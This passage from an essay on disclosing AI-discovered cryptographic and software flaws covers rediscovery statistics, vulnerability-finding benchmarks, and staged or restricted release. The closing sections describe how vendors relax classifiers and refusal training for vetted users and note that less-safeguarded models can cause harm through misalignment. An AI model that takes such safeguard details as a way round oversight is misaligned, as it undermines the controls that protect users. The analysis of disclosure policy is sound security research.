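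A method for breaking a cipher resembles the master-key case, because each organization has to replace the cipher in its own systems. A bank can install post-quantum encryption without knowing how the attack works, so publishing the method would do little to protect the bank and would help every attacker who can follow the mathematics. Cryptographers are the main exception, since they would need the method to check whether it extends to other ciphers, including the replacements.

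A model that finds flaws gives attackers and defenders the same ability. Anthropic predicted in 2026 that such models would help defenders more in the long run but could help attackers first if developers released them carelessly. It gave this as its reason for limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners under Project Glasswing. Murphy and Stone summarize a 2019 result by Garfinkel and Dafoe that supports both parts of the prediction. More searching favors attackers when both sides search only a little, because the defender has probably not found the same flaw. It favors defenders when both sides search a great deal, since defenders can eventually find nearly every flaw in a system that doesn't change. But real systems change, and finding a flaw helps a defender only if someone fixes it.

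Methods for making models safe are an exception to the claim that AI research favors attackers. Only a few companies train the strongest models, so a published training method could protect most users of those models without any effort on the users' part. Disclosing filters calls for more caution. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that articles their detector had let through were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

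Evidence of what a model can do is useful mostly as a warning, so its value depends on what defenders have already heard. After December 2, 2026, another announcement that AI has found a weakness in encryption would change few plans, but an estimate of how much computing power the attack needs would change many.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented inputs illustrates how the speed of the fix and the chance of rediscovery interact. Suppose organizations replace a weak cipher at a steady pace over T months. Attackers don't know the method for breaking it at first, but they rediscover it at a constant monthly rate h, so h = 0.03 means a chance of roughly 3% each month.

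After t months, a fraction 1 − t/T of the systems still use the old cipher, and the chance that attackers have the method is 1 − e^(−ht). Multiplying these and adding up the results over the whole migration gives the expected exposure, which is the number of months an average system spends unprotected while attackers know how to break it:

T/2 − 1/h + (1 − e^(−hT))/(h²T)

If the developer publishes the method at once, attackers have it from the first day and the exposure is simply T/2.

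| Choice | Months to migrate (T) | Monthly rediscovery rate (h) | Expected exposure in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the method at once | 12 | Attackers already know | 6.0 |
| Warning without the method | 18 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| Silence | 60 | 0.02 | 9.1 |

The inputs reflect an assumption that people migrate fastest after an attack is published, because it frightens them. After a warning, they migrate a little more slowly than that, and attackers are encouraged to look for the method, so h is higher than under silence. Silence still leads to the most exposure because migration takes so long. When h is small, exposure is close to hT²/6, so doubling the migration time T roughly quadruples it. Even if the warning led attackers to the method on the first day, exposure would be 9.0 months, slightly less than under silence.

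Publication is better than the warning when h, the monthly rate at which attackers find the method, exceeds about 0.26 under the warning. At that rate, attackers have a better than even chance of finding the method within three months. Silence is better than publication only if h is below about 0.012, which gives attackers roughly a 13% chance of finding it within a year.

The warning's advantage also depends on a quick migration. NIST's usual estimate for adopting new encryption is 10 to 20 years. If the migration took ten years whatever the developer did, publication would give 60 months of exposure, and a warning with h = 0.03 would give about 36. Secrecy would then prevent only two fifths of the exposure, not three quarters, because attackers would probably find the method while most of the migration was still unfinished.

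The calculation omits several things that could change the answer. The most serious for encryption is recorded traffic, which remains exposed even after a system has migrated and dropped out of the calculation. If the recorded messages stay sensitive for 20 years, a rate of 0.02 makes it almost certain that someone will learn the withheld result while they still matter. This is a strong argument against withholding, because only faster migration would then really help, by reducing the amount of vulnerable traffic that can be recorded.

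The calculation treats one rediscovery as if every attacker then had the method. An intelligence service that found it would probably keep it secret and use it on a few valuable targets, whereas publication gives it to everyone. The calculation therefore overstates the risk of withholding for a small business, but it is more accurate for a foreign ministry, which such a service is more likely to target. An attacker who knows a method may also lack the computing power to run it.

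Migration is rarely steady, either. Organizations like those that Murphy and Stone describe would finish last, perhaps years after the average organization. A constant h is also unrealistic, because searching probably gets easier as AI models improve.

### How often people rediscovered flaws before AI tools

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery of software flaws. Both were meant to inform the US government's equities review, in which officials decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence use.

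*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report by Ablon and Bogart for the think tank RAND, studied a private group's collection of software flaws unknown to the software's makers, using data from 2002 to 2016. Less than 1% of the flaws had become public after 90 days, and about 5.7% after a year. After 14 years, the longest interval in the data, only 40% had become public, according to CyberScoop. The average flaw survived for 6.9 years.

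Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection was small and possibly unusual, and that the study didn't quite measure whether a hostile party had found the same flaw, which is what critics of government secrecy worry about. A criminal or spy who found a flaw and kept quiet would not appear in the data, so the real rate of rediscovery may have been higher.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead used software makers' records of more than 2,600 flaws, mostly serious ones, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 3.5% in OpenSSL (2 of 57 flaws), 10.8% in Chrome and 21.9% in Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first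 report.

Those figures come from a revised version dated October 2017. The rates for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points higher in the July version. Some of the Chrome "duplicates" turned out to be repeated reports by one person or by Google's own automated testing system. The correction didn't change the paper's conclusion, but it shows how much a rediscovery rate depends on who counts as a separate discoverer.

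The two studies disagree partly because they looked at different flaws. A group that collects flaws for attacks wants ones that will stay secret, whereas people who report flaws to Google often search the same popular products with similar tools. Herr and colleagues could also observe rediscovery only between the first report and the public fix, since few people report a flaw once it is public. Both teams presented their results in a joint Black Hat session, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, where Ablon warned in a slide that the choice of time interval can change the rediscovery rate significantly.

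In the worked example's terms, RAND's yearly figure corresponds to an h of about 0.005. Herr and colleagues treat their Chrome and Android figures as annual rates, which would make h about 0.01 to 0.02. At any of these rates, a warning with an 18-month migration would leave about a month of exposure or less, far below the 6.0 months for publication. If these rates still held and also applied to ciphers, withholding the method would be an easy choice.

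### Rediscovery with AI tools

The maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, believe the old rates of duplicate discovery no longer hold for flaws found with AI. In 2026 they changed their instructions for reporting security bugs. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people to treat any bug found with AI assistance as already public, because such bugs keep reaching the security team from several researchers at once, "often on the same day". In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained of "enormous duplication" from people running the same tools, in a post quoted by Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*.

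If two strangers typically find a flaw on the same day, keeping it secret for 90 days protects nobody. But the maintainers have not published how often they receive duplicate reports. Their impression comes from bugs that widely available tools can find, and duplicates are more annoying and memorable than single reports. Even so, the maintainers read the reports and found the pattern strong enough to change their rules. They still ask reporters not to publish the code that triggers a bug.

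By contrast, two parties that searched FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, were credited with finding different flaws. *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* reports that the project published eight security advisories in April 2026. Three credited a researcher at Anthropic using Claude, and three others credited AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding flaws and employs the article's author, Fort. Six advisories are too few to estimate how often separate searches find the same flaw, and the credits don't show whether either party also found one of the other's flaws but reported it second.

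The use of similar models may explain some of the difference. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search 20 software projects for bugs of all kinds and compared the results with the bugs that human maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best agent found only 20.8% of the bugs that the maintainers fixed. Most of its other findings were real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed. Within the same type of bug, the findings from repeated runs of one model overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times as much as they did with the human fixes.

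This makes the 2017 rates a poor guide. People may take years to notice a bug that an AI agent found, while another user of the same model might find it the same afternoon. However, maintainers' fixes don't reveal every bug people knew about, and most of the bugs in the study weren't security flaws.

Models also miss flaws that similar models find. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 12 core components of Windows, without the source code or any hint about where the flaws were. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws and Claude Opus 5 found 56. Three models whose weights anyone can download found 13 to 19 each. For 77 of 110 findings of previously unknown flaws, another model had already inspected the same function (a named section of a program) by the same point in its budget but never reported a flaw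 there.

An attacker with a downloadable model would therefore have missed most of what the best model found, at least with the same budget. A larger budget can help a strong model a lot. GPT-6 Sol found 43 of its 116 flaws in the last third of its budget. The weaker models gained much less from continuing, and one downloadable model found only two more flaws in the last third. So h depends heavily on which models attackers have, and somewhat on how much they can spend.

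A model may miss a flaw that it found in an earlier, identical run. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), which used small JavaScript programs, 85% of the known flaws that models found turned up in all five identical scans. In *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), which used real software, 62% of successes appeared in only some of four identical passes. An attacker who runs a model once may therefore miss a flaw, but can run it again for little money.

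### What the eight-model test measured

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it highlighted a 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that let a stranger on the network take over the machine. Mythos had found and exploited the flaw without human help. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* then reported that all eight smaller models tested could detect it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. People often describe all eight as open models, but at least one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, is proprietary. The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models*, shows how some readers took the result.

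Fort gave each small model the faulty function, explained what the function did and which value came from the network, and asked for a security assessment. Fort states plainly that this did not test whether the models could find the flaw on their own. If they could, there would be little point in restricting Mythos or keeping quiet about what it found. AISLE also sells a system built around such models, so it has a commercial interest in the view that the system matters more than the model.

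The models also often reported flaws in safe code. After a reader raised the issue, Fort gave six of them the corrected version of the function, three times each. Only one model recognized every time that the code was safe, and three reported a flaw every time. If a model reports a flaw in both versions, its correct answer on the vulnerable one doesn't show that it can tell them apart. Only one of the eight models fully explained a subtler flaw that Mythos had found in OpenBSD, a related operating system.

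Later experiments made the models search more code. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the complete files containing six flaws linked to Mythos, with three attempts at each flaw. Only 6 of the 54 attempts identified the right flaw. GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts, but Kimi K2, which had detected it in Fort's test, failed every time. The paper also lists "Claude Opus 4.7", but the identifier it gives belongs to Claude Opus 4 from May 2025, so its weak result may be poor evidence of how newer Claude models would perform.

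In *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar ran AISLE's published scanning program with two downloadable models on about 50 FreeBSD files. Both models seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw at first. When clearbluejar repeated the steps that had failed, one model caught the flaw in 17 of 17 tries and the other kept it in 11 of 14. False alarms were the bigger problem. One of the original scans had reported 30 flaws as confirmed, but only one was real, and it was a different flaw. An extra check on whether an attacker could reach the code cut those 30 to five, and it kept the FreeBSD flaw when clearbluejar ran the check on that finding.

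| What the models received | Result for the FreeBSD flaw | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty function and an explanation | 8 of 8 models detected it | Fort |
| The complete files that contained it | GPT-5.5 found it in 3 of 3 attempts, the Claude model in 1 of 3, Kimi K2 in 0 of 3 | David and Gervais |
| About 50 files from the same part of the system | Two models missed it at first and caught it in most repeated checks | clearbluejar |

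The lower two rows aren't directly comparable. David and Gervais asked for one finding at a time, so a model that chose another suspicious line failed. The scanning program could list many candidates, which made it more likely to include the right one but left a person to sort through the rest. In both experiments, someone who already knew the answer chose the code.

Simecek and colleagues, who also work at AISLE, tested this halfway stage on a larger scale. They told ten inexpensive models which files to read and asked them to find 95 flaws that AISLE's system had discovered. The best model found 65 in four passes. Of the 11 flaws that every model missed when given a generated summary of the code, nine were in programs written in C, the language of much internet infrastructure. The researchers did not count false alarms, though the models typically produced three or four distinct reports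 for each flaw they rediscovered.

Fort's test therefore measures recognition, which is only one part of discovery. Someone hunting for an unknown flaw must also decide where to look and work out which of many alarms are real. But recognition is what an attacker needs after a careless warning. If a developer announces that a certain file in FreeBSD contains a serious flaw, the attacker knows where to look, and cheap models may be able to do much of the rest. A warning that names only the operating system leaves the attacker far more work.

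### Estimating the rate for a particular finding

No study has measured how quickly AI tools rediscover a weakness in a cipher. The only recent case is the near-simultaneous discovery by Anthropic and OpenAI. If attackers were as capable as OpenAI and typically needed two months, h would be about 0.5, above the 0.26 at which publication becomes better than the warning in the worked example. But this is weak evidence about attackers in general, because it is a single case and the two discoveries may not have been independent.

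Weaknesses may also not be found at a steady rate. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), eight AI agents looked for flaws in proposed changes to software. Together they missed 23 flaws, far more than if their mistakes had been independent, and all eight found only one more flaw than the best four. Models that tend to miss the same flaws could leave a weakness undiscovered for a long time, until a better model lets many people find it at once.

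If attackers know nothing for m months and then all learn the method at once, the expected exposure is (T − m)²/(2T). For the hypothetical 18-month migration, a warning leads to less expected exposure than immediate publication if attackers take more than about 3.3 months to learn the method. If they take a year, the expected exposure is only one month.

Before announcing a weakness, a developer can gather some evidence about whether disclosure would help attackers. It could give the strongest downloadable models the public description of the cipher or program, count how often they find the weakness, and then repeat the test with the draft warning added. If the models succeed without the warning, attackers may already have the method, and withholding it will protect few people. If they succeed only with the warning, the draft is too specific. Repeated failure is weaker evidence, since an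 attacker may spend more money, have better mathematicians or wait for the next model.

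## Choosing how much of a finding to publish

After estimating who would gain from disclosure, a developer has to decide how much to publish. It can publish everything, tell the affected party first, hold back the technical detail for a while, give only a warning, or publish a mathematical proof that the result exists. In 2026, Anthropic and Google tried nearly all of these options for disclosing attacks on encryption.

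### Full publication: the HAWK and AES attacks

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic released two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found with little human help. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) came with a technical paper on each attack, code, and a record of the model's reasoning as it reached the main idea behind one of the attacks.

The first attack concerns HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It had passed two rounds of expert review over two years and was a candidate to become a NIST standard. Its secret key is a set of short arrows that generate a lattice, and its public key gives only the arrows' lengths and the angles between them. An attacker has to reconstruct a suitable set of arrows to forge signatures. Two cryptographers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already shown that the right kind of hidden symmetry would roughly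 halve the number of dimensions the attacker has to search. They said at the time that this did not affect HAWK, but Mythos found such a symmetry. The project took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

The table combines Anthropic's figures for HAWK-256 with estimates for the larger versions from Straznickas and Weis's *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. The first row uses different units for work from the other two.

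| Version | Purpose | Cost of recovering a key before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Practice target for researchers | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | Proposed for real use | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | Proposed for real use | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

Anthropic's code should recover a HAWK-256 key in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). Attacking HAWK-512 now takes about four trillion times less computation than before, but a machine performing a billion billion steps per second would still need about ten million years to do it.

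The second attack is on AES, the cipher that encrypts much of the world's data once two parties share a key. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. The strongest earlier attack of this type on seven rounds builds a huge table of intermediate results and looks up guesses in it, and one stage has to try 256 possible values. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try them all. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but Mythos found other ways to reduce the work, and Anthropic puts the overall speedup at 200 to 800 times. The attacker would still have to persuade the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages under one key, which is far beyond anything practical.

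Anthropic judged publication safe because nobody had to change any software in use. HAWK was only a candidate for standardization and nobody protects data with seven-round AES, so an attacker who learned the techniques had nothing to use them on.

Withholding the techniques would probably not have kept them secret for long. Saarinen (2026) writes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that HAWK's designers knew most of the ingredients well. Another research group already had a related but weaker result, and later wrote that AI had outpaced the group.

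Anthropic also published the prompts for the AES work. They contain almost no cryptography. The researchers, who were not experts in the field, mostly used them to tell the model to stop looking for easy results. An attacker could conclude that money and access to a model like Mythos can replace much of the expertise, which is arguably more useful to know than either attack.

### What cryptographers could check

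Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it. The code recovers a key, signs a message with it and passes the signature to NIST's reference program, which accepts it. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew their scheme on July 29, one day after publication. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored the lost security, but it would also have reduced HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction.

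The AES attack is much harder to check because nobody can run it at full scale. Anthropic's code carries out the whole attack on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key, then measures separate parts of the attack on real seven-round AES and estimates the total computation needed. Two researchers at the company needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the method was correct. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that it isn't clear how real the speedup is, and that models are better at producing results that look right than results that are right. Publishing the details allowed other people to look for a mistake, but checking the attack still takes a lot of work.

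A mistaken attack on HAWK from the previous month shows why that matters. On June 25, four researchers published a method that they thought would recover HAWK keys in polynomial time, meaning that larger keys would add relatively little protection. The method relied on four assumptions, which the researchers said they had not tested. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with AI help. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a toy version of size 8, and in none of 51 attempts at size 16. The fourth assumption was wrong, and the researchers accepted this within a week of publishing.

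If they had instead told NIST privately that HAWK was broken and warned the public without giving the method, organizations might have abandoned the scheme because of a faulty argument, and few people could have found the fault. HAWK did turn out to be weak, but for a different reason.

### The argument for openness and its limits

Cryptographers often extend Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher's security should not depend on keeping its design secret, to cover attacks as well. They argue that a cipher is already unsafe if it is secure only while nobody knows a certain piece of mathematics, and that hiding the mathematics just delays its users finding out. NIST's earlier competition for post-quantum standards fits this argument. Researchers broke one candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop, and because they published the attack while SIKE was still a candidate, few people had to replace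 anything.

But the principle is advice about building a system. It doesn't settle what to do when a system that millions of organizations already use has failed, and publishing the attack method won't make them replace it immediately. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December affect cryptography already in use, which is the important difference between them and HAWK. Anthropic had already written in its July announcement that researchers should consider how to react if a model found an attack with immediate real-world impact, and that the answer would need input from academia, government and industry.

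### The lattice papers of November 2026

The papers Anthropic published on November 30 were a harder case because they concerned standards that organizations were already adopting. They describe a quantum algorithm for attacking problems on module lattices, which have a repeating algebraic structure that makes encryption faster. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on these lattices.

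The attack's running time grows much more slowly than that of earlier attacks as each structured block of the lattice gets larger. However, ML-KEM and ML-DSA use blocks of a fixed size, 256, and their stronger versions have more blocks. At that size, the new algorithm is far slower than earlier attacks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that attacking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits.

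Publication was therefore safe for the moment, because the attack requires too much computation and a large quantum computer, which nobody has. But CIRG expects people to improve the attack soon, and Anthropic invited them to try by publishing it. The benefit is that defenders will probably hear about improvements that academics find, whereas they would not hear about an intelligence agency's.

Anthropic had shared the full method with several CIRG members before publication, so the group could use AI models to optimize the attack and estimate how much computation it would take. That estimate, which defenders lack for the withheld weaknesses, let CIRG recommend continuing to move to the NIST standards, choosing the highest security level that an application can support, and combining schemes based on different mathematics. The group also reported that some of Anthropic's other findings strengthened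 the case for slower schemes built on unstructured lattices.

CIRG asked AI developers to also publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they spent on each. Failed attacks are among the safest things a developer can publish. They help defenders choose what to rely on, while attackers learn mainly where not to look, though a stronger model could occasionally use a list of abandoned ideas as a starting point.

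### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, describe coordinated disclosure as a compromise between two positions. One is never to publicize a flaw, because criminals could use the information. The other is to publicize it immediately, so that users can protect themselves and makers have to act.

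A publication deadline keeps the maker, who hears of the flaw first, from ignoring the report indefinitely. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such reports, traditionally publishes 45 days after the first contact. Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws, gives makers 90 days. Under a policy it adopted in 2021, it normally waits 30 days after a timely fix before releasing technical details. During the embargo, the maker can write a patch, but the product's users know no more than attackers do. If someone else discovers the flaw then, users are exposed without knowing it. The Linux maintainers treat bugs found with AI as already public because of this risk.

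Anthropic followed a version of this procedure for HAWK. It told the designers in June, shared advance copies with the US government and industry partners, and posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list on the day it released the papers. Nobody used HAWK, so the designers needed the advance notice to check the attack rather than to write a patch.

Anthropic sent drafts of the lattice papers to outside cryptographers and the US government on November 16, two weeks before publication (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). This allowed CIRG to publish its assessment on the same day as the papers, so readers who saw an alarming claim could immediately find out how little it threatened them. But on November 28, before the papers came out, the Guardian reported that AI developers were holding back major findings about cryptography, and people spent the weekend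 guessing what they were. Some of those rumors may have concerned the separate, withheld weaknesses.

A weakness in a widely used cipher doesn't fit this procedure well, because there is no single maker to tell and no patch that would end the embargo. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that finders often wait longer than usual when a fix requires new hardware or a change to a technical standard. They argue that this applies to elliptic-curve cryptography, so withholding attack details follows normal practice. That is reasonable, but an embargo that lasts until everyone has migrated could run for more than a decade. Without an end date, it no longer puts pressure on anyone and is hard to distinguish from permanent secrecy.

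### Delaying the details and the exploit code

A finder can also publish in two steps, first announcing the flaw and the patch, then later explaining how to exploit it. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes current best practice as a timely patch followed by full technical details 30 days later. The delay gives users time to install the patch before unskilled attackers can copy the attack.

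People in computer security have argued for decades about whether the second step should include working exploit code. With the code, defenders can test whether their systems are vulnerable, confirm that a patch works and write rules that detect the attack. The code also makes it harder for a maker to dismiss a flaw as theoretical. But anyone can use the code to attack the many organizations that haven't installed the patch. Withholding the code does little to stop skilled attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed and write their own exploit.

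AI models weaken the case for publishing a description of a flaw while withholding the exploit code. Anthropic says Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every program the company tried it on. If an attacker's model can turn a description into an exploit in an afternoon, withholding the code for 30 days protects few people. The finder then has to delay the description too, or accept that users are safe only until attackers write their own exploit.

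The case for releasing code is strongest when the code can't harm anyone. Anthropic's HAWK program is restricted to attacking HAWK-256, but this restriction matters little because the accompanying paper explains the full method. The larger versions are safe because attacking them would take too much computation. Trail of Bits released code that exploited a flaw in some of Google's software after Google had fixed it.

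Researchers' incentives also favor publishing attacks. Babbush and colleagues write that developing better quantum attacks on cryptography brings scientific prestige, while discussing the practical consequences is often taboo. Scientists who follow these incentives will tend to publish the attack and leave others to plan the move to quantum-resistant cryptography.

### GPT-2 and staged release

Developers can release models, as well as descriptions, in stages. OpenAI made this approach well known in February 2019 with its language model GPT-2. It released a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence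 of misuse. By then, two students had published a replica of the full model.

The nine-month delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions and build detectors for generated text. Little misuse appeared, so it's unclear from this case whether the delay prevented harm or was unnecessary. In 2020, OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an online service. This let the company cut off abusive customers, which it couldn't do once people had downloaded a model.

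Releasing in stages works better for models than for methods. A developer can release a small model that is useful to researchers without giving them the abilities of a large one, but a specialist who sees half of a mathematical shortcut may be able to work out the rest.

### Warning without the method

A warning that identifies the affected system lets defenders start replacing it. Attackers also learn from a warning that a flaw is worth looking for and, if the warning is specific, where to start.

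Anthropic gave a warning of this kind in July about LEA, a cipher for small devices. The company said Mythos could recover the key of a version with 13 of the full cipher's 24 rounds in under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best published attack needed about 2⁸⁶ steps. It postponed publishing the method because it was still working out the attack's exact limits. Manufacturers choosing a cipher could already take the smaller safety margin into account, and no deployed product was in danger.

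Babbush and colleagues think a warning about quantum attacks should always estimate the computing resources they would need, because people who overestimate those resources will wait too long to migrate to quantum-resistant cryptography. But publishing an alarming estimate without evidence causes problems too. A cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, so someone could profit by inventing an attack and betting that the price will fall. Outsiders would struggle to tell that person from an honest researcher who withholds the method. Google's researchers tried to solve this problem with a zero-knowledge proof.

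### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, suppose Alice has used the elliptic-curve arithmetic described earlier to publish a point A = *a*P, and wants to convince Bob that she knows the secret number *a*.

She picks a new random number *r* and sends Bob the point R = *r*P. Bob then flips a coin. If it lands heads, he asks for *r*, and if it lands tails, he asks for *r* + *a*. He can check either answer by multiplying it by P, which should give R for heads and R + A for tails.

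Someone who could answer both questions could subtract one answer from the other and get *a*. An impostor who doesn't know *a* can therefore prepare for only one of them, and gets caught half the time. An impostor has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 rounds with new random numbers. Bob never learns *a*, because in each round he sees only *r* or *r* + *a*, and either one looks like a random number on its own.

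Alice can do without Bob by preparing many rounds at once and taking the coin flips from a hash of all her points. She can't choose the flips, since changing any point changes the hash unpredictably. Anyone can check the result later. She needs many more than 20 rounds for this, because with only 20 she could retry in private until she got lucky.

More complex systems can prove that a whole program ran correctly on secret data. Trail of Bits gives the example of a program that adds two private numbers and prints 5. The proof shows that the prover supplied two numbers that add up to 5, but doesn't reveal whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

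### Google's proof for quantum circuits

In March 2026, Google Quantum AI and its collaborators announced much more efficient quantum circuits (sequences of operations for a quantum computer) for attacking secp256k1, the elliptic curve that protects bitcoin and Ethereum. One circuit needs at most 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, and 90 million Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive type of operation. The other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Google estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, which did not yet exist, could run either circuit in minutes. Earlier estimates required about 20 times as many qubits.

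The team had published its earlier attack circuits in full but withheld these. Its proof covers the part of the attack that takes the most computation, which is adding two points on the curve. A public program runs the secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checks every answer, and counts the qubits and gates. The inputs come from a hash of the circuit, so Google could not pick easy ones. A circuit that gave wrong answers for even 1% of inputs would have less than a one in 10³⁹ chance of passing every test. Rarer errors might get through, but the attack would still work.

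Defenders got a resource estimate they could check without trusting Google. Attackers got the same estimate, along with two facts about the design that Babbush and colleagues considered unsurprising because earlier work had used the same approach.

In April, Trail of Bits showed that the checking program had bugs. It forged a proof that a circuit used 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and the unpatched program accepted it. The circuit actually used nearly six million Toffoli gates, but a bug kept the program from counting them. Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims were unaffected. A reader of such a proof still has to trust the software that checks it. Even this secretive form of disclosure benefited from openness, since Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had published that software.

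About two months after Google withheld its circuits, Schrottenloher (2026) published complete circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* that needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. By September, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) listed an open circuit that used slightly fewer qubits than Google's and needed about 1.4 million resource-intensive operations per addition, compared with Google's published limit of 2.3 million. The paper cautions that the two teams counted operations and tested correctness differently.

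### A co-author's case against secrecy

Craig Gidney, who helped design Google's circuits, had expected the secret to come out within a year. He explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the team had already published the main trick, a way to multiply using less memory, in a paper on another algorithm four months earlier. Schrottenloher read the team's previous papers and worked out the rest.

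Gidney gives three reasons to expect this kind of secrecy to fail even without such a clue. Announcing a result while keeping the details secret draws attention to the problem, and because quantum computing is a small field, this could multiply the number of people working on the problem a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. Spies and criminals also learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the answer. Gidney concludes that "we should just publish openly."

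All three reasons apply just as well to a warning without the method, including the one from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Gidney's conclusion is more convincing for quantum attacks than for attacks that run on ordinary computers. Two months of secrecy gained Google almost nothing, because nobody had a machine that could run the circuits. If an attack works on existing hardware, a defender could use those two months to replace its most exposed systems.

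## Giving selected defenders access to a restricted model

A head start helps defenders only if they can find out what to fix. A developer can help them do this by giving them access to a flaw-finding model that it withholds from the public. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran large programs of this kind in 2026. The models found flaws much faster than people could repair them, which complicates the debate over how many defenders should get access.

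### How restricted access works

A company testing its own login page may ask a model for exactly the same help as an attacker would. A filter that checks only the request has to allow both or refuse both. Restricted access lets the developer also take into account who is asking.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered two models that it describes as identical apart from their safeguards. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5. Its classifiers, which are programs that sort requests by topic, flag requests about hacking and a few other dangerous subjects, and a less capable model answers those instead. Approved users get Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards. Anthropic has since updated both models.

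OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two safeguards that the company can relax, a system that screens requests and the model's own training to refuse some of them. The lower access tier, Daybreak Blue, removes the screening from general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, offers models trained for security work, which refuse far fewer requests.

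OpenAI measured how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with every safeguard on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. Removing the screening therefore makes almost no difference for the riskiest requests, because the model still refuses them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model released in August, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

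In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that bypasses the password store on Apple computers and decrypts a browser's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber was the only version that complied. A thief could use that tool as easily as a security tester could, so in the Red tier OpenAI has to rely mainly on vetting users to prevent misuse that refusals would prevent elsewhere.

For both tiers, OpenAI verifies the applicant's identity, restricts what approved users may do, has them declare that their work is authorized, and monitors their use. Since September 1, individual users have had to log in with a hardware key, a small device that makes a stolen password insufficient for access.

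Vetting users doesn't ensure that the model itself will behave safely. OpenAI warns that models with fewer safeguards can do harm through misalignment as well as misuse, and it advises customers to keep them off the open internet and away from important systems. It also encourages customers to use a setting in which an automatic reviewer checks risky actions before the model takes them.

A less restricted model can be worse for defense. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test of finding flaws and writing them up, and OpenAI attributes this to the Cyber model's shorter, less detailed reports. A team that mainly wants to check its own code may therefore lose little by staying in the lower tier.

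### Glasswing and Daybreak compared

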